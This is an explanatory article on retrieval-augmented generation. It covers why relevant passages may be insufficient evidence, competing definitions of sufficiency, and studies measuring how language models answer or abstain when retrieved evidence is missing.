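# Retrieval is not verification: answering only when the evidence suffices in retrieval-augmented generation

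## What retrieval does and what it leaves unchecked

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages of text about a question, and a language model writes an answer with those passages in view. Without retrieval, the model can draw only on its parametric knowledge, meaning what its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) have retained from the training text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which gave the method its name, lists the drawbacks of relying on parametric knowledge: it is hard to revise or extend, it offers little insight into where an answer came from, and models sometimes make things up. A document collection outside the model eases the first two problems, since an operator can replace a page without retraining the model and a reader can look up the passage behind an answer.

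The third problem, which is harder to fix, is that a system can retrieve passages that are directly about the question but don't contain the fact needed to answer it. The basic RAG design has no step that checks for this.

### From a collection to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, the operator cuts the documents into passages and builds an index, a data structure for quickly scoring passages against a question. Lewis and colleagues cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. Current systems typically use passages of a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to *Semantics Delivery Network* (Hua and Xiao, 2026), a proposal for delivering web passages to language models.

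When a question arrives, the retriever scores passages against it. The older of the two common methods, BM25, counts shared words. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive its formula, which in the usual case gives a passage $d$ and a question $q$ the score

$$\sum_{i \in q} \frac{tf_i}{k_1\left((1-b) + b\,\frac{dl}{avdl}\right) + tf_i} \cdot \log\frac{N - n_i + 0.5}{n_i + 0.5}$$

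The sum runs over the words of the question. Here $tf_i$ is how often word $i$ occurs in the passage, $dl$ is the passage's length, $avdl$ is the average passage length, $N$ is the number of passages in the collection, and $n_i$ is how many of them contain the word. The logarithm makes rare words count for more. The fraction rises with each repetition of a word but levels off below 1, so repeating one word can add only a limited amount to a passage's score. The operator sets $k_1$, which controls how fast the fraction levels off, and $b$, which controls the correction for length.

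Counting words fails when the question and the passage use different ones. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* that is answered by a passage containing the word "villain". Their alternative, dense retrieval, uses two neural networks called encoders. One turns every passage into a list of 768 numbers, and the other does the same for the question. The system measures the similarity of a question and a passage by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives the dot product. Training adjusts the encoders so that questions score highly with the passages that answer them. A passage can therefore score well without sharing any words with the question.

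Under either method, the system sorts the passages by score and keeps the top $k$, where $k$ might be 5, 20 or 100. It then gives the question and these passages to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. The passages supplied for one question form the evidence set.

### One question and three passages

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) illustrates the gap with the question "When was *Parasite*'s director born?" and three one-line passages. One names Bong Joon-ho as the director, another gives Bong's birth year, 1969, and the third mentions an award the film won in 2019.

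The director passage and the birth passage together answer the question. If both are true, *Parasite*'s director must have been born in 1969. This relation, in which the truth of a text guarantees the truth of a statement, is called entailment. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) uses it to define when evidence supports an answer. Passages can entail an answer even when they are inaccurate.

If the award passage replaces the birth passage, both passages are about *Parasite* and one identifies the man the question asks about, but neither gives his birth year. The only year they contain is 2019, which has the right form for a "when" question but is the wrong answer to this one. The evidence is relevant because it concerns the question's subject, but it is insufficient to answer the question.

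Neither of the two useful passages is enough alone, because the director passage leaves out the year and the birth passage gives the year but doesn't link Bong to the film. Questions like this, which require combining several facts, often from different passages, are called multi-hop questions, and each fact is one hop. Qiu and colleagues conclude that sufficiency is a property of the whole evidence set, because checking one passage at a time cannot detect a missing hop.

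A language model given only the birth passage might still correctly answer "1969", because its parametric knowledge very likely includes who directed *Parasite*. But the answer would be unsupported, because the evidence set doesn't link the man to the film. This hardly matters for a famous film, but it matters more when the question is about a firm's current contracts or last week's change of staff. The model's stored information on these may be stale or missing, and the operator installed retrieval precisely to avoid relying on it.

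Lewis and colleagues counted this ability as an advantage. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, their system gave the correct answer in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained it. A system that can only copy spans from its passages would have scored zero. In the other 88.2% of these cases, the output of their system did not match the reference answer.

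### How the needed passage loses its place

The BM25 formula shows how a search can return the wrong pair of passages. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that a collection has one million passages, of which 200 contain "Parasite", 100,000 contain "born" and half contain "was". The logarithm then gives these words weights of about 8.5, 2.2 and 0. If the three passages are of average length and $k_1$ is 1.2, a word that occurs once contributes its weight divided by 2.2. The director passage and the award passage both score about 3.9, entirely from the film's title, while the birth passage scores 1.0. Software that treats "directed" and "director" as the same word would raise the director passage's score further, but the award passage would still outrank the birth passage. So would the 198 other passages that mention *Parasite*, if they are of ordinary length, so even a top-100 list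 could miss the birth passage.

A dense retriever may do better here if its encoders happen to place Bong near his film, but nothing in the question's wording points to him. Like BM25, it also scores each passage separately. Robertson and Zaragoza explicitly assume in their framework that a document's relevance can be assessed "without reference to other documents", though they concede that this is arguable. The assumption is plainly a simplification for a multi-hop question, because the usefulness of the birth passage depends on also having the director passage.

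Retrieved passages can also lack the answer to a question that needs only a single fact. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a Google Research article, gives the example of a trivia question that asks which famous laboratory contained the room 404 after which the "Page Not Found" error is named. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server cannot find a page, perhaps because the address was mistyped, is closely related to the question but does not name the laboratory.

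Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, measured how often the tables that retrievers rank as closest to a question fail to answer it. For each of 209 questions, they built a group of tables in which one contains the answer and several near-copies do not. In their opening example, the question is which supplier had deliveries more than two weeks overdue in the third quarter of 2023. The table with the answer scores 0.88, but a table covering the wrong periods scores 0.89, apparently because it contains the value "14 days". Across the benchmark, the best dense retriever ranked a table from the right group first for 67.0% of questions, but ranked the table with the answer first for only 18.2%, roughly what picking at random within the group would achieve. These retrieval errors also made the generated answers worse. A generator given the correct table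 reached an F1 score (a measure of agreement with the reference answer, with a maximum of 1) of 0.755, while the best result with five retrieved tables was 0.330.

Tian and colleagues designed those near-copies to be confusing, which partly explains the size of the gap. They also collected 77 questions about naturally occurring tables. On those questions, one retriever found the right group 94.8% of the time but the right table 14.3% of the time.

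### Why a top-k search cannot report a miss

A lookup by exact name can fail visibly. If a browser requests an address from a web cache that does not hold it, the cache reports a miss, and the browser fetches the page from elsewhere. Hua and Xiao point out that a top-k search has no equivalent of a miss. Every passage in a dense index has some similarity to every question, so there are always $k$ nearest ones. If the birth passage is deleted from the collection, the search for *Parasite*'s director still returns a full list, with another passage in its place.

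BM25 is a slight exception because it gives no score to passages that share no words with the question, so it can in principle return fewer than $k$ passages, or none. This rarely helps when the question is in ordinary English and the collection is large, since some passages will contain a common word from the question, such as "born".

Retrievers miss the answer often enough to matter. On Natural Questions, Karpukhin and colleagues found that the top 20 passages included one containing the answer for 78.4% of questions with dense retrieval and 59.1% with BM25. These results are from 2020, but even the better retriever returned 20 passages without the answer for about a fifth of questions, and those lists looked no different from the others. A passage can also contain the answer without supporting it. For example, a passage about the 1969 Moon landing contains "1969", but it doesn't show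 that some other event happened that year.

One might hope to read the failure off the scores, by rejecting any list whose best score is low. The way retrievers arrive at their scores gives little reason to expect that to work well. Robertson and Zaragoza's derivation drops every quantity that is the same for all documents, because removing it leaves the order unchanged, and they warn that the result is not easily converted back into a probability of relevance. Dense retrieval has a similar weakness. For a question $q$ with one relevant passage $p^+$ and irrelevant passages $p_j^-$, Karpukhin and colleagues train their encoders to minimise

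$$-\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)} + \sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p_j^-)}}$$

Adding the same amount to every similarity in this expression leaves its value unchanged. Training therefore rewards scoring the relevant passage above the others, whatever the scores themselves are, so no fixed score comes to indicate that the evidence is sufficient.

Operators use score thresholds anyway. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) notes that popular toolkits such as LangChain and LlamaIndex support them, and tests the practice with 11 retrievers on 28 datasets. It measures AUROC, the probability that a successful search gets a higher confidence value than a failed one, so 0.5 is chance. When the top retrieval score was the confidence value, the best retrievers reached an AUROC of about 0.75 on datasets that mostly require matching the topic. On questions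 that require logical reasoning, every retriever tested fell between 0.520 and 0.611. Using the difference between the first and 25th scores raised the maximum on those questions to 0.653. A generator that answered only the tenth of those questions with the highest top scores got 65.8% right, compared with 63.5% when it answered all of them. Selecting the tenth by score difference instead raised accuracy to 74.1%.

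The pattern of retrieval scores evidently carries some information about whether a collection covers a topic. In *Your Retriever Already Knows*, Veselý, Průšek and Franc (2026) searched documents from the Czech nuclear regulator and mixed in questions on topics the collection does not cover. The top score was useless for spotting these questions (0.489). A predictor trained on 24 features, most of them describing the shape of the score list, reached 0.934, because searches for an absent topic tend to return results with similar scores. On a larger benchmark of eight subject areas, the predictor averaged 0.856 when trained on examples from the same area and 0.706 when tested on an area left out of training. Retrieval scores can therefore provide a statistical hint that a topic is missing. The hint takes little computation and is most reliable where the operator has labelled examples from the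 same kind of documents.

These predictors forecast whether a search will succeed, but success as they define it differs from sufficiency. Holdcroft and colleagues count a search as successful if it returns at least one relevant document, so the director and award passages would pass. Veselý and colleagues require at least one page that answers the question by itself, so the director and birth passages would fail, although together they contain everything needed.

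### Answer, search again or decline

A sufficiency gate checks whether the retrieved evidence is enough to answer the question and allows an answer only if it judges that it is. Researchers define "enough" in several ways, which do not always agree. Generators often answer even when the evidence is missing and they are instructed not to, so leaving this check to them is unreliable.

If the evidence fails the gate, the system can search again. The director passage supplies Bong Joon-ho's name, so a second query can ask for his date of birth and would probably find the missing year. In agentic search, as Hua and Xiao describe it, a model identifies what is missing, queries, reads and repeats, so it has to judge at every turn whether it has enough. The system can also search outside its collection, such as on the live web. Or it can abstain (decline to answer), with or without saying what is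 missing. Rashtchian and Juan describe the ideal as a correct answer or, when key information is lacking, an "I don't know".

For every question, the system has to decide from the passages it holds whether to answer, search again or decline, and each choice has a drawback. Chen and colleagues observe that a retrieval service without a signal that evidence is missing must either present incomplete evidence as complete or repeat the outside search for every query, even when the first passages were sufficient. A gate that is too strict rejects questions whose answers are in the evidence set, perhaps spread over two passages. One that is too lax lets the generator give wrong answers, such as 2019 for the birth year of *Parasite*'s director.

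## Deciding what counts as sufficient evidence

Studies have proposed three standards a gate can use to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. One judges the passages against the question alone, another against an answer the system has already drafted, and the third against a list of facts the question requires. All three accept the two passages that name *Parasite*'s director and give his birth year, but they give different results when passages contradict each other or are false. The studies also differ on whether the generator may fill a gap from memory.

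### Three definitions

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say that a question $Q$ paired with a context $C$ (their term for the evidence set) has sufficient context if and only if there is an answer $A'$ that is plausible for $Q$ given the information in $C$. A plausible answer has to be of the right kind, so a question about someone's birthplace calls for a location. Applying the definition does not require knowing the correct answer. Joren and colleagues wanted this because a gate has to work on live questions, which have no answer key.

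The word "plausible" in the definition seems looser than intended. Given only that Bong Joon-ho directed a film that won an award in 2019, 1969 is a plausible year of birth, but so is 1959. According to the text leading up to the definition, a context must contain the information for a "definitive" answer, and it can be insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. The worked examples follow this stricter reading, so it is the better one to use.

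SURE-RAG, a system by Qiu and colleagues, takes the question, a drafted answer and the evidence set, and assigns one of three labels. "Supported" means the evidence set entails the draft's central factual content, and "refuted" means it contradicts at least one central claim. "Insufficient" covers everything else, including missing hops, passages that mention the right entities without the needed relation, and unresolved conflict. Only a supported draft may be given as the answer. The labels come from fact-checking, where the 2018 benchmark FEVER classifies claims as supported, refuted or "not enough information" by comparing them with Wikipedia.

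Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, define an evidence set as sufficient if every fact needed for the answer is either stated in a passage or follows from facts that are. Their system, Certify, breaks the question down into these facts. The *Parasite* question requires the director's identity and year of birth. A question about which of two films came out first requires both release dates. No passage has to state which date is earlier, because that follows from the two dates.

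With such a list, a failed check also shows which fact is missing. But if the list omits a requirement, incomplete evidence can pass. Zhang and Sun prove that Certify answers only from sufficient evidence, assuming that the requirements are correct and that the system has matched passages to them correctly.

### Some answer or this answer

Joren and colleagues distinguish their definition of sufficient context from entailment. An entailment test checks whether, given the context $C$, a particular answer $A$ is the answer to the question $Q$. Sufficiency requires only that $C$ entail some answer to $Q$, which may differ from the one being tested. For example, the reference answer may concern one person while the passages describe another with the same name.

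Measurements show the difference. Joren and colleagues labelled 115 question-context pairs by hand for sufficiency and used an entailment model to check whether each context entailed the reference answer. When the model found entailment, the human label was "sufficient" 93.8% of the time. However, the model found entailment in only 72.6% of the contexts labelled sufficient. Some of that shortfall is probably model error. The model scored long contexts in chunks and kept the highest score, so it could easily miss an answer spread over two chunks.

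The distinction also affects what a system should do after a failed check. Suppose the draft answer to the *Parasite* question is "2019". If the system has the director passage and the birth passage, the evidence refutes the draft and is sufficient to answer the question, so the system needs a new draft. If it has the director passage and the award passage, the evidence arguably still refutes the draft, since a director can't make a prize-winning film in the year they are born. But neither passage contains the right year, so the system needs another search. The label "refuted" is therefore not enough to choose between redrafting and searching again. Qiu and colleagues abstain on both refuted and insufficient drafts, but keep the labels separate because contradicting evidence means something different from missing evidence.

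### Why the whole set counts

The sentence "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't establish where Bob was born. Joren and colleagues use it to illustrate that a model should not infer connections that are absent from the context. The context would be sufficient to answer where Bob was born if it also included the facts that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, but it would need both.

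A checker that scores passages one at a time has to combine the scores, and Qiu and colleagues argue that the usual methods fail. Taking the highest score lets an answer through when one passage looks supportive but evidence for a required hop is missing. Averaging the scores lets neutral passages dilute a single decisive refutation.

Zhang and Sun prove that a system that stores only which fact leads to which other fact cannot distinguish "a and b together yield c" from "either a or b yields c". In the *Parasite* example, the director's identity and the birth year would each be linked to the answer, but the links would not show that the answer needs both.

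In practice, judges sometimes don't evaluate the context as a whole, as the set-level definition requires. In some experiments, Joren and colleagues used a cheaper judge with a small input limit. They split each context into chunks of 1,600 tokens and counted the whole context as sufficient if the judge accepted any one chunk. This can miss an answer that depends on two facts in different chunks, and it can't detect contradictions between chunks.

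### Ambiguous passages and ambiguous questions

Joren and colleagues classify the context "Ali lives in Paris" as insufficient for the question "What country does Ali live in?" Most readers would answer France, but Ali might live in Paris, Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, since no train runs from Texas to France. More generally, Joren and colleagues count a context with several plausible answers as sufficient only if it also provides enough information to distinguish the versions of the question that would lead to each answer.

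Many places and people share names, so a judge that applied this standard to every name would reject much ordinary evidence. In practice a judge has to dismiss remote possibilities, and the definition gives no threshold for how remote they must be. Even the train journey, by their own account, makes it only "almost certain" that Ali lives in France, which is weaker than strict entailment.

They are more lenient when the ambiguity lies in the question. For "What sport does Mia play?", a context might describe a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. They count this as sufficient because the context has an answer for whichever Mia the user means. The natural response would give both sports and say which Mia plays which, but a system that has to return a single short answer would have to guess.

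The boundary between sufficient and insufficient context is not always clear, though. One of their examples of insufficient context is for the question "Who is the spouse of a cast member from King of the Mountain?" The context lists many cast members, and nothing in it or the question indicates whose spouse to name.

### When passages disagree

A contradiction can be as hard to detect as a missing hop. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) builds test cases from FOLIO, a set of logic problems. It instructs a model to add one or two statements that conflict with the existing premises about half the time. Discovering the conflict must take at least one step of inference, so a direct denial of a premise doesn't qualify.

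Once a system has found a contradiction, it needs a policy for whether to answer. In *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a generator to withhold unsupported answers. Under their policy, which differs from those above, the generator should answer if the context contains sufficient correct support for the reference answer, whatever else it contains, and abstain otherwise.

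Suppose the search for *Parasite*'s director has found the director passage and one or more passages about Bong's year of birth, some of which wrongly give it as 1972. If nothing in the passages explains the discrepancy, the policies have the following results.

| Birth years in the passages | Joren and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues, for the draft "1969" | Zhang and Sun, rule used in Certify | Li and colleagues |
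|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Sufficient | Supported | Answer 1969 | Answer 1969 |
| 1969 and 1972, one passage each | Insufficient | Insufficient | Answer with the year found first | Answer 1969 |
| 1969 in two passages, 1972 in one | Insufficient | Insufficient | Answer 1969 | Answer 1969 |
| 1972 only | Sufficient | Refuted | Answer 1972 | Abstain |

Joren et al. and Qiu et al. both treat disagreement between passages as a defect in the evidence. Qiu et al. specify "unresolved" conflict, so the evidence may still suffice if the passages themselves settle the disagreement, as when a later notice corrects an earlier one.

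Li and colleagues argue that a generator shouldn't refuse to answer just because its passages disagree. In training, they add distracting passages to the supporting ones and keep the reference answer as the target, so that the generator doesn't learn to abstain when passages conflict. This makes sense when the trainer knows which side is right. After deployment, the generator has to distinguish sound passages from distractors without that information.

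Certify groups the values that passages give for a required fact and picks the one that the most passages support, or the earliest one found if there is a tie. Zhang and Sun also built a stricter version, which abstains when a rival value has at least as much support as the chosen one. They selected the permissive version using 200 validation questions per collection, so the choice may suit those collections better than others. The passages came from Wikipedia, and most of Certify's mistaken matches there involved passages about a different entity, often one with a similar name, so many of the rival values were probably misreadings rather than real disagreements. The number of passages is a poorer guide on the open web, where ten pages may copy the same error.

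Under Zhang and Sun's definition, an extra passage can never make a sufficient evidence set insufficient, because the set still states the same facts. The passage can only change the decision about whether to answer, by introducing a rival value. Under the definitions of Joren and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues, the 1972 passage makes the evidence insufficient. A system that keeps searching under their definitions would have to judge the whole set again after each new passage, even if it had already found the set sufficient.

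### What the generator may add from memory

Joren and colleagues describe the ideal system as one that answers correctly if the context contains enough information "when combined with the model's parametric knowledge", and otherwise abstains or asks for more. The model may therefore use its memory to fill gaps in the context. They label sufficiency from the context alone, so a system doesn't always have to decline when the context is labelled insufficient. One of their questions asks which role an actress in *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles, and a model that remembers the sitcom can supply the missing information. Divide-Then-Align, a training method from Li and colleagues, follows the same policy by teaching a model to abstain only when neither its memory nor the retrieved passages suffice.

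Li and colleagues give memory a smaller role, in which it may help the generator interpret a passage but cannot justify an answer that the passages don't support. They illustrate this with an event that has moved to a different room. If a notice names the new room, the generator should give it. If the notice confirms only that the event has moved, the generator should abstain rather than repeat the old room from memory, which would be an unsupported answer.

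The choice between these policies changes what counts as an error. If a generator receives only the passage with Bong's birth year and answers "1969", Joren and colleagues would count the answer as correct because it matches the reference. Li and colleagues count any answer as a failure if the context doesn't support an answer to the question, even if it is true. Error rates from the two studies therefore measure different things.

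It is hard to distinguish interpreting a passage from adding information it lacks. A reader can infer Ali's country from the train journey only by knowing that Marseille is in France, which the context never states, yet Joren and colleagues count that context as sufficient. They classify the context as insufficient for a similar question, which asks who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. According to the context, this is a video game and Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse in cartoons, so the reader has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. It is not obvious why geography counts as background knowledge and the link between Mickey's Safari and Mickey Mouse does not. Li and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by using existing datasets, whose annotators marked the documents that support each answer.

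The choice between the policies can reasonably depend on what the user needs. *Evidence-Gated Scientific QA with Explicit Abstention and Page-Level Provenance* describes a system that answers high-risk scientific questions only when it can cite the supporting document and page. Li and colleagues' policy suits such a system, since a fact recalled from the model's memory has no page to cite. For casual questions about films, refusing to use a correctly recalled fact mostly makes the system less useful.

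### True answers and justified answers

These disagreements follow an older one in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justification. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) hold that a belief is justified if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at the time. On this view, someone who believes a claim without evidence and happens to be right has a true but unjustified belief. Likewise, the director and award passages alone do not justify a generator's answer of "1969", even if it is correct.

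When the evidence is equally balanced, the fitting attitude is to suspend judgement. Feldman and Conee's example is whether the number of ducks in existence is even. A system is in much the same situation when one passage gives Bong's birth year as 1969, another gives it as 1972, and there is no reason to prefer either. Certify's tie-break is hard to defend on this view, because the order in which a search returns passages is not evidence of when Bong was born.

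Feldman and Conee also distinguish a justified belief from a well-founded one, which the person must hold on the basis of the evidence. In their example, Alfred has good evidence for a conclusion but believes it because he likes the sound of the sentence. His belief is justified but not well-founded. The same problem can arise when the passages support "1969" but the generator produces the year from memory. A check on the evidence set would accept this answer. The problem would appear only when the operator updates the passages and the generator keeps giving the old answer.

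Well-foundedness also requires that a belief not rest on part of a person's evidence when a larger body of that evidence fails to support it. This condition matters for Certify when passages conflict, because Certify gives its generator only the smallest set of passages needed to derive the chosen value. That set excludes passages for a rival value, so the system must weigh them before selecting the set, since the generator does not receive them.

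Under reliabilism, the main opposing theory, a belief is justified, roughly, if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. This offers some support for letting a generator use its memory. Feldman and Conee answer reliabilism with a case from the philosopher Laurence BonJour, in which a clairvoyant correctly believes that the President is in New York. The clairvoyant's power is reliable, but the clairvoyant has no evidence of having it, so Feldman and Conee conclude that the belief is not well-founded. Ordinary perception differs, they argue, partly because people have plenty of evidence that it usually works.

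An operator who has measured how often a model's memory is right could claim similar evidence. But Feldman and Conee's other objection to reliabilism, that a process's reliability depends on how one classifies the process, would still apply. A model may recall facts about films reliably and facts about one company's contracts very badly, so the operator would need a separate measurement for each kind of question.

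A justified belief can also be false. Gettier (1963) takes this as a premise in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* and shows that even a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. In one example, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His conclusion is true and justified, but he doesn't know it, because he reached it through a false belief about Jones.

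The same thing can happen to a RAG system. Suppose one passage wrongly names Wes Anderson as the director of *Parasite*, and another correctly gives Anderson's birth year as 1969. Together they entail that the film's director was born in 1969. The evidence set meets all three definitions and the answer is true, but only because the actual director, Bong Joon-ho, was born in the same year as Anderson.

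More often, a false passage will lead to a false answer. If the only passage about the birth wrongly gives 1972, Joren and colleagues would still count the evidence as sufficient, because they explicitly allow a sufficient context to contain an incorrect answer. In their own data, some answers were marked wrong despite sufficient context because the source contradicted the reference answer. Some of those reference answers may themselves have been wrong, and Joren and colleagues defined sufficiency without a reference answer partly to avoid depending on them. Zhang and Sun likewise state that a certificate from Certify means that the passages contain every required fact, not that the answer is correct.

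False evidence can look as strong as true evidence. To test misinformation, *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* has a model rewrite the evidence for a claim so that it opposes the original findings. The prompt requires the same number of statements, with the same tone and complexity, and asks for altered findings instead of simple negations. If the original statements were enough to establish a conclusion, the rewritten ones may well be enough to establish the opposite. A judge that sees only the question and the rewritten passages would have little reason to reject them.

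Li and colleagues require correct support, so they would want the system to abstain when the passages give only 1972, which is the wrong year. But correctness is defined by a reference answer that the system doesn't have when it is in use. To catch the error, it would need something beyond the passages, such as a record of which sources are trustworthy or another search that finds the right year. Feldman and Conee similarly argue that whether a person's belief is justified depends on the evidence the person has, not on how carefully they looked for it. An evidence set can therefore be sufficient even if one more query would have shown that it was wrong.

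## Finding out what models do when evidence is missing

With a definition of sufficiency, researchers can sort a system's errors by whether the evidence was sufficient. Joren and colleagues give every response two labels, and different combinations of the labels point to different faults. The first label records whether the passages were sufficient, and the second records whether the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or abstained.

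| Evidence set | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | The system worked | Reading failure | Needless refusal |
| Insufficient | The model remembered or guessed | Retrieval failed and the model answered anyway | Retrieval failed and the model held back |

If a system answers the *Parasite* question with 2019, the retriever may have missed the birth year. But if it retrieved both useful passages, the generator misread them, and a better retriever wouldn't help. An overall error rate combines these cases, so an operator can't use it to estimate how much a sufficiency gate would help, because a gate can only stop errors in the bottom row.

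### How models behaved in 2024

Joren and colleagues used three sets of questions. One was the 452 FreshQA questions that don't rest on a false premise. They are about facts that change over time, and the dataset links to pages that should answer them. The other two were 500-question samples from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, many of which need facts from several passages. An automatic judge rated the passages sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions but for fewer than half of the others. This table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, first with sufficient and then with insufficient passages.

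| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

Even with sufficient passages, the three larger models failed to answer 11% to 33% of questions correctly, usually giving a wrong answer rather than abstaining. Sometimes the model had all the facts but failed to combine them or got the arithmetic wrong. In many cases, Joren and colleagues could not determine the cause. Gemma failed on most FreshQA and MuSiQue questions even when the passages were sufficient, so its operator would gain more from a better generator than a better retriever.

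They also report that models abstained less when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's fell from 34.4% to 31.2%.

These pairs probably don't compare the same questions. With passages, Claude answered more than half the questions correctly on each of the three datasets, so it can't have abstained on 52% of all the questions. The figure does fit the roughly 102 FreshQA questions with insufficient passages, since 53 abstentions out of 102 is 52.0%. Gemini's 18.6% fits them too, as 19 out of 102. If this reading is right, Gemini's abstention rate still fell, because without passages it abstained on every FreshQA question. The size of Claude's fall is uncertain, and GPT-4o's was small in any case.

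Rashtchian and Juan, two of the original researchers, also report that Gemma's rate of wrong answers rose from 10.2% without passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones. Gemma is by far the weakest of the four models in the table. Chen and colleagues repeat the figures without naming the model.

Models differ widely in how often they answer wrongly when the retrieved passages are insufficient. On 115 difficult questions labelled by hand, Joren and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave wrong answers in 15.4% of such cases, Gemma in 34.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 40.4%. Retrieval can still reduce errors overall. For the small model Mistral 7B, adding passages reduced wrong answers from 63.6% to 59.4% on MuSiQue and from 60.4% to 44.2% on HotpotQA, counting sufficient and insufficient passages together.

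### Correct answers from insufficient passages

Joren and colleagues report that leading models still answered correctly in 35–62% of cases where the retrieved evidence was insufficient. They examined such cases and found several explanations for the correct answers.

Some correct answers given without enough evidence are lucky guesses. Some questions have only two possible answers, such as whether the United States has a total eclipse this year or which of two bands has more members. When a question is ambiguous, the model may happen to choose the interpretation that the reference answer is based on.

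In other cases, the passages supply part of the answer and the model adds the rest, for example by remembering which role an actress played in a sitcom. The model may also already know the whole answer. GPT-4o answered 48.0% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without any passages, and Joren and colleagues believe that this knowledge explains most of the correct answers. But they found many correct answers even after removing the questions that a model could answer without retrieval, so insufficient passages can help a model find the answer.

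Labelling errors account for some of the rest. The judge may have rejected passages that were sufficient, or the grader may have accepted a wrong answer. One borderline question is how many cyclists have won all three of women's cycling's equivalents of the Grand Tours in the same year. The passages list the events and their winners, and the difficulty is cross-referencing them. If the lists are complete, the evidence is arguably sufficient, which would make the label wrong.

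Joren and colleagues don't say how common each explanation is. Their human-labelled questions suggest that the 35–62% range depends heavily on which questions are used. On these questions, models given insufficient passages answered correctly only 7.7–23.1% of the time and abstained 50.0–73.1% of the time. The questions were deliberately difficult, so better labels explain at most part of the difference in accuracy.

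A gate that blocks every answer when the evidence is insufficient would also block these correct answers, which is a loss only if the operator allows the generator to answer from memory.

### When retrieval makes models abstain more

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) found that retrieval increased abstention. Their questions were about the video game *Minecraft*, whose developers regularly add new items. The systems could search only wiki pages from before 31 March 2025, but 300 of the 1,000 questions were about facts from pages created later. Most models could not have learned these facts in training either, and the researchers found no sign that any had when they tested the models without retrieval.

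One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The correct answer is four, but the retrieved pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would provide zero points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and don't count it as a correct abstention, because the model had no basis for saying that the item doesn't exist.

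They tested 27 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. On average, these correctly abstained on 17.1% of unanswerable questions without retrieval and 56.4% with five retrieved passages. The increase was statistically significant in 38 configurations, and it remained when they also counted premise denials as abstentions. Letting a model search again when it judged its passages insufficient reduced the average abstention rate to 46.4%.

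The conflict with the 2024 results may come largely from how often each model abstained without passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every FreshQA question without passages, so retrieval could only lower its rate. Gemini 3 Flash correctly abstained on 3.7% of the new *Minecraft* questions without passages and on 71.3% with them. A passage that lists four armour types but not copper may reveal a gap that the model would otherwise fill in. So retrieval does not always make models overconfident.

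Among the 20 models with downloadable weights, those with more parameters answered more of the answerable questions correctly but were no better at recognising the unanswerable ones and abstaining. Release date made no significant difference either.

### Passages that come close to an answer

How a model responds to an insufficient passage depends heavily on the kind of passage. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) gave models one document at a time. Some documents supported the answer, some were on topic but unhelpful, and others came from a search for a different question. Yeh and Li also checked which questions each model could answer without a document.

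When given a document from a different search, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B abstained on about 98% of trivia questions. When given an on-topic but unhelpful document, it abstained on 74.2% of the questions it could not answer from memory and answered 25.1% wrongly. With this kind of document, it got only 8.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly right again, abstained on 61.8% and answered 29.7% wrongly.

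The base version of the model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, still got 79.5% of the familiar questions right with an unhelpful on-topic document, but it answered 72.4% of the unfamiliar ones wrongly. For this model, instruction tuning produced most of the abstention, but it also suppressed answers the model would otherwise have given from memory.

To look for a cause inside the models, Yeh and Li compared the numbers a model computes at the end of its prompt with and without a document. Documents from a different search changed these numbers most, and models abstained more often when the change was large. On-topic documents changed the numbers little, whether or not they helped. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that models react more to an obvious mismatch in subject than to a missing fact.

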